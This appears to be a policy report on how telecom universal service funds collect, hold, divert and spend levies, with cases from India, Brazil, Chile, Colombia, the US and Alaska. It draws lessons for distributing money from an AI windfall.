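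BharatNet shows how such delays add up. The Indian cabinet approved the current phase in August 2023. BSNL, the state telecom company that manages it, invited bids in February 2024 and opened them that August. It signed four of the 16 contracts in June 2025, just as the monsoon stopped the digging. At the end of 2025 it was inviting bids for another four for the second time. States and ministries were slow to grant permission to lay cable, and BSNL was late in appointing the engineer who certifies the work, which delayed payments that required certification. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026), which covers a second parliamentary review, also lists disputes with contractors and contractors' lack of capacity as causes. For 2025–26 the government budgeted 284 billion rupees for the whole fund, then cut this to 96.5 billion. By the end of December the fund had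 spent 56 billion.

Some of this delay is a safeguard. The BharatNet contracts release construction money only when a complete loop of cable is working. A fund that paid when contracts were signed would have a higher disbursement rate, but it would also pay for cable that was never laid.

A fund can end up with no bidders if its rules don't let it subsidize running costs. Suppose a rural mast costs $100,000 to build and $15,000 a year to run, and brings in $5,000 a year from customers. Even if the fund pays the whole construction cost, the company loses $10,000 a year, so it does better not to bid. Covering that loss for ten years would take another $100,000, which most African funds have had no power to offer. Many of the people Okeleke's team consulted saw unfunded running costs as the main reason some projects failed after completion.

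### Remedies in the telecom record

Chile avoids building up unspent money by choosing projects before requesting funds. Early each year municipalities report what they lack, the telecom undersecretariat uses the reports to draw up a list of projects, and a council approves it. The undersecretariat then asks the finance ministry for money. Parliament grants it through the yearly budget, not a levy. The grant has recently been about $40 million, and anything unspent goes back to the treasury. Between 2015 and 2020 the fund paid out between 45 and 99.9 per cent of its yearly allocation, averaging about 82 per cent.

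Those rates look far better than India's, but they measure spending against a budget that officials had already fitted to their projects, while India's measure it against everything the levy brought in. The method also has drawbacks. In Chile's worst year, more than half the money parliament had set aside for rural connections went back to the treasury. Taxpayers bear the cost instead of phone customers, which is probably fairer, but parliament has to approve the fund's money again every year.

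Colombia combines a levy with a yearly budget and usually spends about 90 per cent of that budget. But the budget also pays the communications ministry's operating costs, which took up 30 per cent of spending in 2015 and between 10 and 20 per cent in the following years. Ministries seldom have trouble spending money on operating costs, so the share of project money that gets spent may well be lower.

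Okeleke's team reported in October 2023 that Ethiopia was about to bring in a rule that would lower companies' charges if its fund spent too little two years in a row. The country was still setting up the fund, so the rule had no results yet.

In a rough test on India's accounts, a version of the Ethiopian rule that counted only payments and required two consecutive years below 75 per cent would have cut the Indian levy after 14 of the fund's 22 years. That would have kept the balance down but would not have sped up any tenders. The Ethiopian wording also counts commitments, so a government could satisfy it by announcing a large programme. India's commitments exceed its balance, so it might never have triggered the rule.

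Lowering or suspending the levy is easier. Trinidad and Tobago's regulator had no projects under way, so it sent operators no bills for 2017–18 and credited them for the year before. The fund in the worked example had $200 million at the end of year 2 and paid out $140 million over the next three years, so it could have suspended its levy for those three years and still made every payment.

Operators also want lower levies, but these help only if the fund has more than it needs. India's commitments exceed its balance by about 743 billion rupees, roughly four years of recent collections. If BharatNet goes ahead on schedule, a cut now would leave the fund short, but if spending stays at its recent pace, the levy will keep collecting about twice as much as the fund can use. A regulator could resolve this by basing the rate on signed contracts, since plans without contracts do not cost anything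 yet.

### How fast could anyone spend an AI windfall?

The Windfall Clause would also produce income by formula, but the income would be far larger and rise much more steeply. If a company's annual profit grew from $1 trillion to $2.4 trillion, its payment under the schedule would be 28 times as large. The table compares the payments at those two profit levels with the amounts existing institutions handle in a year.

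| Yearly sum | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, average since 2002 | about 3 |
| Windfall payment on a profit of $1 trillion | 8.8 |
| International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, planned for 2025–28 | about 33 |
| All official aid from rich countries, 2024 | about 210 |
| Windfall payment on a profit of $2.4 trillion | 250.8 |

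One company's annual payment would exceed all the aid that rich countries' governments gave in 2024. Okeleke's team calculated that near-universal mobile broadband in six African countries would need $1.9 billion in subsidies over eight years, which is less than three days' worth of that payment.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small early payments partly so that the distributor could learn its job. That would help, but not enough to prepare it for a jump of this size. Suppose the distributor is spending $8.8 billion a year well when the larger payments begin, and then doubles its spending in each of the next four years, which would be extraordinary for any aid organisation. Over those four years it would spend $264 billion and receive about $1 trillion. The remaining $739 billion would be roughly 70 times the present balance of India's telecom fund.

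The UN's fund for AI would be far smaller, but it would concentrate on countries with minimal expertise, where a ministry may have nobody who can write a tender for a computing centre or judge the bids. Payments that depend on results would reach these countries late, just as BharatNet's contractors were paid late. Because the fund relies on gifts, a large balance would also give donors a reason to stop giving.

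In-kind contributions can also go unused, but the unused amount would not appear in a fund's balance. If a company offers $10 million of computing credits and recipients use $2 million before the rest expire, the company can still announce a $10 million contribution even though it gave only $2 million. A fund that accepts credits should therefore report how much recipients used.

### Saving on purpose

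A distributor could reasonably decide to spend a windfall slowly. Suppose it receives $250 billion a year, earns 4 per cent after inflation on its investments, and pays out 4 per cent of its assets each year. The returns cover the payouts, so its assets grow by $250 billion a year. It pays out $10 billion in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $100 billion in the tenth. Other institutions would have time to grow along with it.

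After ten years this distributor would have paid out $550 billion of the $2.5 trillion it had received, or 22 per cent. India's telecom fund has paid out a much larger share, nearly half of what it received. But the distributor would have followed its payout rule, and the money it held back would still be earning income for later recipients. American law already applies a similar rule to private foundations, which generally must pay out about 5 per cent of their investment assets each year.

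A large balance is harder to judge in a fund such as PM CARES, an Indian emergency relief fund that the prime minister chairs and that took in large donations during the Covid-19 pandemic. Basu (2026), in *PM CARES corpus at Rs 8.4K crore, spending falls*, reports that it spent 8.8 million rupees in 2024–25, about 0.01 per cent of its balance of 84.5 billion. An emergency fund should have money left when there is no emergency. But if it has no published rule for how large the reserve should be or when it can be spent, donors cannot know whether the balance is prudent or excessive.

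A reserve has proved useful in at least one telecom fund. Jamaica charges its levy on incoming international calls, and income fell sharply when people moved to WhatsApp and similar services. In 2018–19 the fund collected only about half of what it had budgeted. It kept paying for projects by drawing down its reserve, from 14.4 billion Jamaican dollars in 2017 to 12.9 billion in 2019. An AI levy whose base could shrink in the same way would also need a reserve, perhaps enough for a year or two of spending.

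The case for saving is weaker when the need is urgent. A village without a network loses the benefits of one every year that the money stays in the bank, and the mast will cost about the same later. A windfall from AI might be different, because it could be more than the distributor could sensibly spend at first. But paying it out slowly favours people who will be alive in 30 years over those who are poor now, and if AI makes the world as rich as the Windfall Clause assumes, the later recipients may need the money less.

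### Cash without projects

Cash transfers avoid most causes of delay because nobody has to design a project, run a tender or inspect a mast. The payer needs a list of people, a way to confirm who they are and a way to send them money. Alaska's oil fund already pays residents a yearly dividend this way.

India allows an unusually direct comparison because the same government runs both a telecom fund and direct cash payments. *Digital India plugged welfare leakages* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the prime minister, Narendra Modi, put the total paid straight into people's bank accounts at nearly 50 trillion rupees, more than $500 billion. One scheme alone, which pays farmers every four months, had sent out over 4 trillion rupees. The telecom fund paid out about 0.9 trillion in roughly its first 23 years. The direct-payment totals are a politician's figures for his own programme,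 and his claim that direct payment has saved 5 trillion rupees from "wrong hands" depends on a guess about how much the old system would have lost. Even if the totals are somewhat inflated, they show that the Indian government can move money quickly when it does not have to build anything with it, so general incompetence cannot explain so wide a gap.

Rich countries have moved even more money in a short time. In the spring of 2020, the US tax authority sent 159 million pandemic payments, worth about $267 billion, in roughly two months. That is slightly more than the yearly windfall payment would be on a profit of $2.4 trillion.

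Both governments already had lists of people to pay. The American authority used tax records, and India had spent years giving its people digital identity numbers and bank accounts. An international distributor would have neither, and would need each government's help to find that country's citizens. The hardest people to pay are those without documents, accounts or phones, many of whom live in places that telecom funds have not reached. A payment system for them would have to be ready before the windfall arrived, and building it could stall for the same reasons that other projects do.

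The transfers would also be large relative to the economies that received them. Shared equally among the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, $250.8 billion comes to about $310 each a year. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where about three quarters of some 100 million people are that poor, the transfers would total around $23 billion, at least a fifth of the country's annual output. If farms and traders could not increase supplies as fast as demand grew, some of the money would go into higher prices. A distributor could raise payments in steps and watch prices, which is much easier than speeding up a building programme.

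Cash would not replace the telecom fund either. People usually spend 2 per cent of their income on calls and data, so a person who received $310 would spend about $6 of it a year on them. That would help some people in the usage gap to buy a little data. It would rarely be enough for a company to build a mast in a village that has none, so somebody would still have to run the tender.

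## Who holds the money and how it is diverted

Levies usually bring in money before there are projects to spend it on, so somebody has to hold it in the meantime. Governments always have other uses for the money, and how easily they can divert it depends on where it is held.

### Five places to keep a levy

Most of the African funds that Okeleke's team surveyed are part of the telecom regulator. The table compares this arrangement with the other four. The advantages and weaknesses it lists are mostly inferences from how each arrangement works.

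| Holder | Example | Who releases the money | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Uganda | The regulator | Shares staff and offices, so it is cheap to run | One body collects the money, spends it and reports on the results |
| Separate agency | Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire | The agency | More room to make its own decisions | Has to pay for its own staff and needs a firm legal basis |
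| Ministry | 8% of surveyed countries | The minister or senior officials | Can fit projects to national policy | Spending can follow the minister's political needs |
| Treasury | Senegal | The treasury, to a unit under the communications ministry | Ordinary public accounting rules apply | The holder has its own uses for the cash |
| Central bank | Cameroon | The ministry for posts and telecommunications | No single body can take the money | Three bodies have to act before anyone gets paid |

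How the money reaches the fund matters more than the name on the account. If companies pay a regulator or an agency directly, the money can stay out of the general budget, and a finance minister who wants it has to take it openly. Money paid to the treasury goes into the general budget, and the fund's managers have to request it. Outsiders often cannot tell which route the money took, because fewer than a third of African countries regularly publish what their funds collected, spent and still hold.

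### Four things called diversion

Suppose a levy raises $100 million in a year and $30 million reaches projects. People may call the other $70 million "diverted" in four different situations.

| What the government does | Where the $70 million is | Can the fund still get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in the general budget until parliament releases it | Mixed with other revenue, and probably spent | Only if parliament votes for it |
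| Freezes it to improve the budget balance | In the fund's account, but blocked | Yes, when the freeze ends |
| Borrows it | Spent, in return for a promise to repay | Yes, when the loan falls due |
| Spends it on other purposes | Gone | No |

Freezing a fund's money reduces the government's measured deficit. Suppose a government collects $100 million for the fund and $900 million in other revenue, and spends $980 million on everything except the fund's projects. If the fund spends its whole $100 million, the deficit is $80 million. If it may spend only $30 million, the deficit falls to $10 million, without higher taxes or cuts to other services. The frozen $70 million also reduces what the government has to borrow from banks and investors. A freeze therefore works like a loan from the fund, usually without interest or a repayment date.

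Open borrowing is the least harmful of the four. For decades, America's Social Security system has lent its surpluses to the US Treasury in return for interest-bearing bonds. Government bonds are also a reasonable place for a telecom fund to keep its reserve, if the fund can cash them when it needs to pay builders.

### India: a balance on paper

Indian operators pay their levy into the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's general account. The government must transfer the money, with parliament's approval, to a reserve fund before the telecom department can spend it on rural networks. Money in the reserve fund does not lapse at the end of the year, according to a Rediff (2015) report on an audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's state auditor.

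According to Deccan Herald, the Indian government received 79.0 billion rupees from the levy in 2013–14 and transferred only 21.6 billion, or 27 per cent, to the universal service fund. The auditor had raised the same problem in each of the four previous years.

TelecomTalk's *DoT diverted Rs. 33,682 crore from USO fund* gives the auditor's totals for the fund's first 12 years. Operators paid 586 billion rupees and the fund paid out 249 billion. The auditor wrote that the rest, 337 billion, "was spent for other purposes".

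The fund's own accounts treat the same money as its balance, which was 279 billion rupees at the end of March 2013. Adding the 79.0 billion collected over the following year and subtracting the 21.6 billion transferred, presumably all for subsidies, gives 336 billion. The auditor was right that the government had spent the cash, and the fund was right to report a balance, which recorded how much the government still owed to rural telecoms. Counting India's 337 billion as both unspent and diverted therefore counts the same money twice.

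The balance also earns nothing. In the published accounts, each year's balance is the previous year's plus collections minus payments, so the government has had an interest-free loan. At 7 per cent, roughly what India pays to borrow for ten years, the 796 billion rupees that the fund had on paper in March 2024 would have earned about 56 billion a year, compared with the 77 billion the fund paid out in 2023–24.

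Telecom is one of many cases in which India has not passed earmarked charges on to their intended funds. The government collected 3.8 trillion rupees in earmarked charges of all kinds in 2023–24, about 11 per cent of gross tax revenue, according to CAG's *Report No. 16 of 2025* (2025). From a sample of records, the auditors found that by March 2024 it had failed to pass on 3.7 trillion rupees, almost a full year's collections.

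The Telecommunications Act of 2023 renamed the telecom fund Digital Bharat Nidhi and widened its purposes. The levy still enters the Consolidated Fund, and parliament must still vote to release it. One benefit of keeping the fund inside the state is that the state auditor can examine it down to single contracts, whereas a private foundation may have nobody to do this. CAG's *Report No. 5 of 2026* (2026), for example, criticised a failure to recover 84.9 million rupees in penalties for late work under a 2017 mobile coverage agreement with the operator Bharti Airtel.

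### Brazil: a freeze that became permanent

Brazil's fund, Fust, began collecting 1 per cent of telecom companies' revenue in 2001 but spent almost nothing on universal service for about two decades. This was partly because the fund was limited to fixed telephony, but the finance side of the government also had a reason to leave the money unspent. Brazil set yearly targets for its primary balance, which is revenue minus all spending except interest. A 2000 fiscal responsibility law reserved earmarked money for its purpose even after the year ended. The government therefore could not lawfully spend Fust's income on anything else, but unspent income still counted towards the target.

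The frozen money did not stay reserved. From 2008 the government used temporary measures to release surpluses in its special funds, mainly to pay down public debt. Brazil's federal audit court reported in 2017 that most of the money Fust had collected had gone to other purposes. Estimates of Brazil's "unspent" billions nevertheless continued to include money that had already been spent.

Brazil's congress rewrote Fust's rules in December 2020. The fund can now make loans as well as grants and pay for broadband delivered by any technology, and a council that includes people from outside the government chooses its programmes. The state development bank, BNDES, began lending the fund's money to internet companies in 2023. But in March 2021 a constitutional amendment let the government use the surpluses of most federal funds to repay debt, so the reform probably did more for new contributions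 than for the old balance.

The freeze and the narrow law reinforced each other. Few people had reason to campaign to release money that could only pay for fixed phones, and the finance ministry had little reason to want a better law.

### The case for letting the treasury have it

Finance ministries have a serious argument for using a fund's cash until it is needed. A government that borrows at 7 per cent while one of its funds earns 5 per cent on a bank deposit loses the difference. On India's balance of 796 billion rupees, that would cost the public about 16 billion a year. Rural villages lose nothing if the treasury pays the builders' bills on the day they arrive.

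India's treasury has recently offered its universal service fund more money than the fund could use, because slow contracts delayed projects, and a separate bank account would not have fixed that.

Earmarking also makes budgets rigid. It fixes today's priorities for years, even if needs change, and each new earmark leaves less for everything else. In 2017 Ghana's parliament responded by capping total earmarked funds at a quarter of tax revenue. A government without earmarks can weigh a phone mast against a clinic each year and choose the better use. Chile does roughly this with its rural telecom grants, which come from the ordinary budget, and it has spent most of the money parliament allocated.

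That argument is much stronger for schemes funded from the general budget from the start than for levies later diverted into it. Chile pays for its rural grants out of general taxes. When India or Brazil puts a levy on phone companies into general spending, phone users pay for things such as the army and pensions through their bills, and the charge takes a larger share of income from the poor. The government also can no longer say that the charge pays for rural service.

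The two positions would be easier to reconcile if the treasury had to pay its normal borrowing rate on the money it kept. It would still save the cost of idle cash, and the fund would grow until it was spent. India's accounts show that this has not happened.

### A fund run by a private company

American regulators tried to limit political influence over the universal service fund. When Congress created the present system in 1996, the FCC decided after some debate that a neutral non-profit would best protect it, according to *Courts Invalidate USAC* (2026), a post on a telecom consultant's blog, POTs and PANs. In 1997 the FCC told an existing association of phone companies to set up a subsidiary, USAC, and in 1998 made it the fund's permanent administrator.

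The FCC's *Brief for Respondents* (2026) describes how the company works. Phone companies, recipients of the money, state regulators and consumer groups nominate its directors, and the FCC's chair makes the final choice. The company bills the phone companies, collects the money and pays it out, but it may not make policy, and anyone who objects to one of its decisions can ask the FCC to reconsider it from scratch. Congress does not vote on the money each year, so the first kind of diversion cannot easily happen. The US Treasury has held the cash since 2018, when the FCC moved it out of private bank accounts.

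Consumers' Research, a non-profit advocacy group, has challenged this system in court since 2021. Its first argument was that Congress had given away its power to tax. The law requires the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" to support the programmes and lets it set the percentage, with no maximum. The group also objected that the FCC had handed part of the job to a private company.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected both claims by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion reads "sufficient" to mean that the FCC may raise neither less nor more than the programmes need. The law also specifies whom the programmes are for and what kind of service they can support, which limits how large the need can grow. Consumers' Research wanted a rule that every tax law must contain a numerical limit. The court pointed out that this rule would uphold a law with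 an enormous numerical cap and no other limits, but strike down one with tight limits expressed in words.

In ruling on the private company, USAC, the court relied on two cases about coal. In 1936 it had struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for their competitors. In 1940 it had approved one that let producers recommend prices to a government agency, which could accept, reject or change them. The justices found USAC's role similar to that of the producers in the 1940 case, because USAC estimates the fund's costs and adds up the companies' revenue forecasts, but the FCC can revise the figures and makes the final decision.

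Consumers' Research then challenged the contribution factor for the last quarter of 2025, which was 38.1 per cent. This time one of its arguments was based on a statute, the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945. That act lets a federal agency create a corporation to act as an agency only under a law "specifically authorizing the action", as quoted in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, a summary from the law firm Wiley.

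On 15 October 2026 three Fifth Circuit judges agreed with Consumers’ Research that Congress never specifically authorised the FCC to establish USAC (*Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, 2026). Because the FCC had relied on USAC's figures, the judges cancelled the 38.1 per cent factor and sent the matter back to the FCC.

The FCC had replied that Congress earlier recognised the authority of USAC's parent association to run a subsidy for poor households. It also argued that Congress had approved USAC after the fact by expressly allowing the FCC to use it for temporary programmes during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that an agency needs no special permission to take advice from an outside body. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, report that the court rejected the first two arguments, along with an appeal to the FCC's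 general powers. The pandemic laws are the FCC's best evidence that Congress knew about the company and did not object, but permission to use a company for temporary programmes falls short of specific authority to create it.

The two rulings are hard for the FCC to satisfy at once. It won in 2025 by showing that it controls USAC closely, but that control makes the company look like an arm of the government, and the 1945 act requires Congress to approve such bodies. A company independent enough to escape the act might well have too much power to pass the 2025 test. Congress could fix this with one sentence naming USAC as administrator, or the FCC could do the work itself.

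The practical effect so far is small. The judges cancelled the factor for one past quarter, and Lide and Stokes note that phone companies still have to contribute. But the same reasoning would apply to every later factor, and Consumers' Research has challenged each one set since the Supreme Court's ruling. Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator* that on 30 November the FCC asked all 17 judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, as did consumer groups and a trade association of rural broadband companies. Neenan reported on 1 December that the order putting the ruling into effect was due the following week, and that the FCC expected it could disrupt the fund immediately.

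The company had run the fund for nearly 30 years, under governments of both parties, when it lost the case. A fund kept far from ministers may avoid diversion but still be vulnerable to legal challenges.

### Does paying everyone protect a fund?

A telecom fund has few defenders, because the villagers it has not reached do not know what it could provide them. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend since 1982, has hundreds of thousands of defenders. It is the best available test of whether a universal payment protects a fund.

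Alaskans created the fund in 1976 by amending their constitution. At least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income goes into it, and the state may invest this principal but not spend it. The investment returns are less protected. For more than 30 years, the state followed a formula, set by state law, that put roughly half of the average returns toward dividends. When officials asked voters in 1999 whether the government could spend some of the returns on public services, more than four in five said no.

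In 2016, after the oil price collapsed, Alaska had a deficit of billions of dollars. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Three current and former state senators sued, arguing that the formula in the law guaranteed the payment. In 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled against them because the legislature has to vote for the money every year, and the governor can veto it. India's telecom levy depends on the same kind of vote.

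The cut hurt Walker politically, and the next governor, Mike Dunleavy, won the 2018 election promising full dividends, but they did not return. Since 2018 a separate law has capped the state's yearly withdrawals from the fund, currently at 5 per cent of its average value, but the legislature still decides how to divide the money between dividends and public services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the old formula would have given well over $3,000.

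Alaskans have received a dividend every year, and the fund has grown to more than $80 billion. Much of the credit for the growth belongs to the constitution, which bars governors from spending the principal. Paying everyone helped mainly by making the cut to the dividend visible. Everyone knew when it happened and how much they had lost, whereas Indian auditors reported the missing telecom money year after year to little effect. But publicity did not restore the dividend formula, because the voters who wanted the dividend also wanted money for schools and no income tax.

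### Where to keep money from AI

A national AI tax would probably follow India's route by default, with the treasury collecting it and the legislature deciding each year how much to pass on. If the money were meant for people abroad, the risk of diversion would be greater than in Alaska, because the Alaskans who lost out could at least vote. The law could lower the risk by making the transfer automatic, as America's universal service system does, and by making the treasury pay interest on anything it held back. It would also need to name the body that runs the fund, so that nobody could later claim the legislature had never approved it.

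A public wealth fund could copy Alaska's constitutional protection for the principal. Alaska's experience suggests putting the payout rule in the constitution as well, although a state with falling revenue would then have to cut other spending or raise taxes when it could not cover both the payout and its other spending. A government could also give each citizen shares of their own, which would be much harder to take back than a yearly payment. In the 1990s, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to the people who became its tycoons. A rule against selling for some years would reduce that risk, but people who need money now would have to wait.

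A private trust keeps the money out of any government's budget. AI companies that set one up by contract would not need the permission that USAC lacked, because the 1945 act restricts federal agencies, not private companies. That could change if an American regulator created the trust and ordered companies to pay into it. The main danger to a purely private arrangement is that its founders can renegotiate it, as OpenAI and its investors did with the cap on returns. This would be harder if the trustees answered to a court and the beneficiaries could sue.

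Finance ministers cannot take money from a UN trust fund, and agreements with the donors limit how the UN can use it. But when member states have paid their dues late, UN managers have covered the gap by borrowing cash left over from closed peacekeeping missions. Donors to an AI fund could forbid such loans in the agreement. Recipients would have less protection than the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, because the UN is generally immune from lawsuits in national courts. A country that did not get its promised computing centre could complain to the steering committee but generally could not sue.

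An international fund saving hundreds of billions of dollars from a windfall would probably put much of it into American government bonds, lending the money to the country that hosts many of the leading AI companies. That is safe as long as relations are good. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and the United States also blocked about $7 billion belonging to Afghanistan's central bank. Both cases involved a war or a government that Washington did not recognise, so a charitable fund would be an unlikely target. But a host government that resented sending a windfall abroad would have the means to stop it. Spreading the investments over several countries and currencies would limit how much any one government could freeze.

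## How paying companies influence the spending

Companies that pay into a universal service fund often receive money from it too. In about a third of the African countries that Okeleke's team surveyed, only operators can draw on the fund. This makes sense because a company with a network 40 kilometres from a village can usually reach the village more cheaply than anyone starting from nothing.

Companies that pay into the fund can also receive money from it, so they have a stake in how it spends. An operator with 60 per cent of the market's revenue pays $60 million of a $100 million levy. It would prefer projects that add to its own network, subsidies that exceed its costs, and no help for a newcomer that might take its customers. It can pursue these aims by influencing the rules on who may receive money, by holding a seat on the fund's board, or by delivering projects in kind instead of paying.

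There is much less evidence of operator capture than of unspent balances, because capture does not show up in the accounts. The best research on excessive subsidies comes from the United States, but a subsidy formula can be too generous even if no company influenced it. Concerns about board seats and delivery in kind rest mainly on the opportunity these arrangements give companies to influence spending.

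### Who picks the project and the price

The table shows how African funds award money and how many respondents in the GSMA's 2023 survey relied mainly on each method. The last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | Respondents | Who picks the project | What sets the subsidy | Where a company can gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 15 | Regulator or ministry | An official's decision | Private lobbying |
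| Competitive bidding | 12 | The fund | The lowest acceptable bid | The tender's conditions |
| Subsidy at an operator's request | 5 | The operator proposes | Negotiation over the operator's estimate | The choice of place and the cost estimate |
| Pay or play | 1 | The operator or the fund | The operator's spending, once approved | The choice of project and the value put on it |
| Direct implementation | 1 | The fund | Contracts with suppliers | The choice of suppliers |

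Okeleke et al. call directives the least transparent method, because companies seldom learn why the authority chose a project. The GSMA represents those companies, but villagers have the same complaint. Directives formally keep operators out of the decision, but they also produce no competing bids to compare, so an official who favours one company is hard to catch.

### How a minimum-subsidy auction works

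The fund first chooses an area and defines the service it wants there, such as a mast that provides mobile internet for ten years. It usually announces the most it will pay. Eligible companies submit sealed bids, with a bank guarantee that the fund can cash if the winner fails to deliver. The company that asks for the least money wins, and the fund pays it as it meets agreed targets.

Suppose a fund auctions a subsidy for a mast and will pay at most $250,000. Company A already has a mast nearby and needs $160,000 to break even. Company B needs $190,000 and company C needs $220,000. A does not know its rivals' costs, so it bids $180,000 to be fairly sure of winning. If the eligibility conditions exclude B and C, and A knows this, A can bid the full $250,000. The fund then pays $70,000 more for the same mast, even though it held an auction.

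Latin American countries tried these auctions earlier and more widely than most. Peter Stern and David Townsend completed the main evaluation in 2006, and Muente Kunigami (2009) summarised it in *Output-Based Aid in Telecommunications*. The evaluation covered 19 countries, 14 of which had created a fund. By the end of 2005, the funds had financed more than 27,000 payphones in nearly 13,000 villages and poor districts, and 19,000 telecentres (shared rooms with computers and phones). The funds had committed almost $300 million, about $6,500 for each payphone or telecentre, and private companies had added up to four times as much.

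In some auctions the winner asked for no subsidy. This is the best argument for auctions, because an official setting the subsidy would probably have paid a company for something it was willing to do for free. It also makes the private investment figure less impressive, since companies might have spent some of that money without a fund. A World Bank partnership that helped pay for the evaluation promotes payment by results, so it had a reason to hope that auctions worked.

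The evaluation also found that auctions suited payphones, which are easy to specify and count, better than telecentres, which need teaching, local support and a purpose, such as schooling, to stay open. Officials designed most projects with little say from the communities. Stern and Townsend suggested reserving part of each year's levy for projects that community leaders propose or endorse. They also suggested special procedures for projects that operators design, which would let companies rather than officials make the first choice of projects.

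### Colombia's forged guarantees

Competitive bidding can also fail without any influence from the companies that pay the levy. The GSMA's consultants praised the administration of Colombia's fund, and in ITU's *Universal Service Fund and Digital Inclusion for All* (2013) Dorward put it in the top class for activity, crediting it with 12,797 rural community phone lines and 1,440 telecentres. But the fund had few internal checks, because the communications minister directed it and the ministry's secretary and treasurer held the same posts in it.

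Transparencia por Colombia's *Unión Temporal Centros Poblados* (2022), a case study that the anti-corruption group compiled from press reports, describes what happened to its largest rural project. In December 2020 the ministry awarded contracts to install internet points in rural schools in two regions. Comcel, a large mobile operator, won one region with 7,468 points. Centros Poblados, a consortium of four firms, won the other, with 7,277 points and a contract worth more than 1 trillion pesos (roughly $300 million).

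The consortium had entered the tender with a forged bank guarantee, and it submitted three more forgeries after winning. The ministry had hired a firm solely to check guarantees, but the firm missed the forgeries. The ministry then paid the consortium an advance of 70.2 billion pesos, about $20 million. By the end of April 2021 the consortium had not installed a single point. In June a lawyer for Itaú, the bank named on the guarantees, told a hearing that the bank had not issued the guarantee in the contract. The ministry cancelled the contract in July.

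At least 58 billion pesos of the advance had gone to a company's account in Delaware to buy equipment, which, according to Transparencia por Colombia, never arrived. Sur's opinion article *El gran robo sobre abudinear y otros hechos*, however, quotes prosecutors as finding that the firms had invested about 54.8 billion pesos in goods for the contract, so the state would have to recover that money through other courts. In December 2021, Gobernación de Arauca's notice *Equidad es conectar a las niñas y niños de la Colombia rural* announced that ETB, Bogotá's telephone company, and a partner would take over the project.

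Most of the firms in Centros Poblados came from construction and engineering, so this was fraud by outsiders, not capture by telecom operators. The nearest thing to improper influence over the tender was that another bidder's lawyer was also advising the ministry's legal office. That bidder won neither region.

Stricter eligibility rules might have kept the consortium out. Three of its four firms had no real experience with internet networks, and two of them had added such work to their registered purposes less than a week before the award. But requiring years of experience running a network would also exclude honest newcomers, leaving the bidding to the operators that pay the levy. A fund that tightens its conditions after a fraud can end up with fewer bidders and higher subsidies, as in the example of company A.

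Paying later is better protection. Chile's fund pays its first instalment when the project is ready for service and the second a year later. Until then the company finances the work itself and provides guarantees worth 2 or 3 per cent of the project. This also favours large companies, because small ones find it harder to borrow. The Dominican Republic compromises by paying 20 per cent on signing, 40 per cent on completion and the rest over five years. Colombia advanced a smaller share of its contract, about 6.5 per cent, so its most serious mistake was failing to ask Itaú whether the guarantees were real, rather than the size of the advance.

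### American subsidies based on reported costs

Around 2010 the American universal service fund paid out about $7.5 billion a year, including about $4.5 billion to companies serving places where phone lines are expensive. The programme originally supported only one company in each area, on the assumption that two could not both survive there. After Congress opened it to competitors in 1996, each newcomer received the same subsidy per line as the established company, whatever its own costs. Payments to newcomers then grew so fast that regulators capped them in 2008.

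A large part of the established companies' subsidy depended on the costs they reported. Berg, Jiang and Lin (2011), in *Universal service subsidies and cost overstatement*, studied 1,136 rural phone companies from 1992 to 2002. The fund paid a company 65 per cent of the part of its cost per line that fell between 115 and 150 per cent of the national average, and 75 per cent of any cost above that. If the average was $240 a year, payments began at $276. A company with a cost of $276 a line that reported $286 would gain $6.50 a line. For a company with 8,684 lines, the sample average, that would be about $56,000 a year.

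Few companies reported costs just below the thresholds in the subsidy formula, and unusually many reported costs just above them. Geography cannot easily explain this pattern, because mountains and long distances would not consistently put costs just above a threshold. The data cannot show whether the companies exaggerated their costs or actually spent more. In at least one criminal case, courts sentenced two executives connected with a company called CassTel for inflating its expenses to obtain $8.9 million, including $3.5 million from the universal service fund.

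In a companion study, *Incentives for cost shifting and misreporting*, Berg, Jiang and Lin (2011) found that capping the total subsidy made companies more inclined to overstate or misclassify costs. This may be because each company was then competing for its share of a fixed sum.

*The Universal Service Fund* (Wallsten, 2011) used data on about 1,400 established carriers from 1998 to 2008 to compare each company's subsidy with its general and administrative expenses, which include management, legal work, accounting and dealings with government. Wallsten controlled for lasting differences between companies, changes from year to year, and the number of lines. Each extra dollar of subsidy was associated with about 59 cents of extra overhead, including about 24 cents of staff benefits.

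Wallsten's first estimate, which used total subsidy and total overhead, is weak evidence that the typical rural company wasted more than half its subsidy. Companies that receive large sums probably dominate that estimate. When Wallsten measured both amounts per line, each extra dollar of subsidy went with only 3 cents of overhead. Some overhead is also necessary, since even an honest company needs accountants. Both estimates found that overhead rose with the subsidy, but they disagree on how much.

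The FCC, the American telecom regulator, replied that such numbers were outdated because in 2011 it had capped support at $250 per line per month and limited corporate overhead, according to the trade news site Telecompetitor. The cap, equal to $3,000 a year, was well below the $5,826 to $24,000 per line that the ten largest recipients by that measure had received in 2010. *Dialing for dollars*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, concluded that phone companies gained more from the programme than rural residents did. The companies answer that without subsidies people in small towns could not afford a phone to call the police or a doctor.

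These studies show that when a subsidy depends on a figure the recipient reports, the figure tends to rise, but they do not show that the companies wrote the formula. Wallsten recommended auctions instead, with a plan for areas that attract one bidder or none.

### Operators as builders and board members

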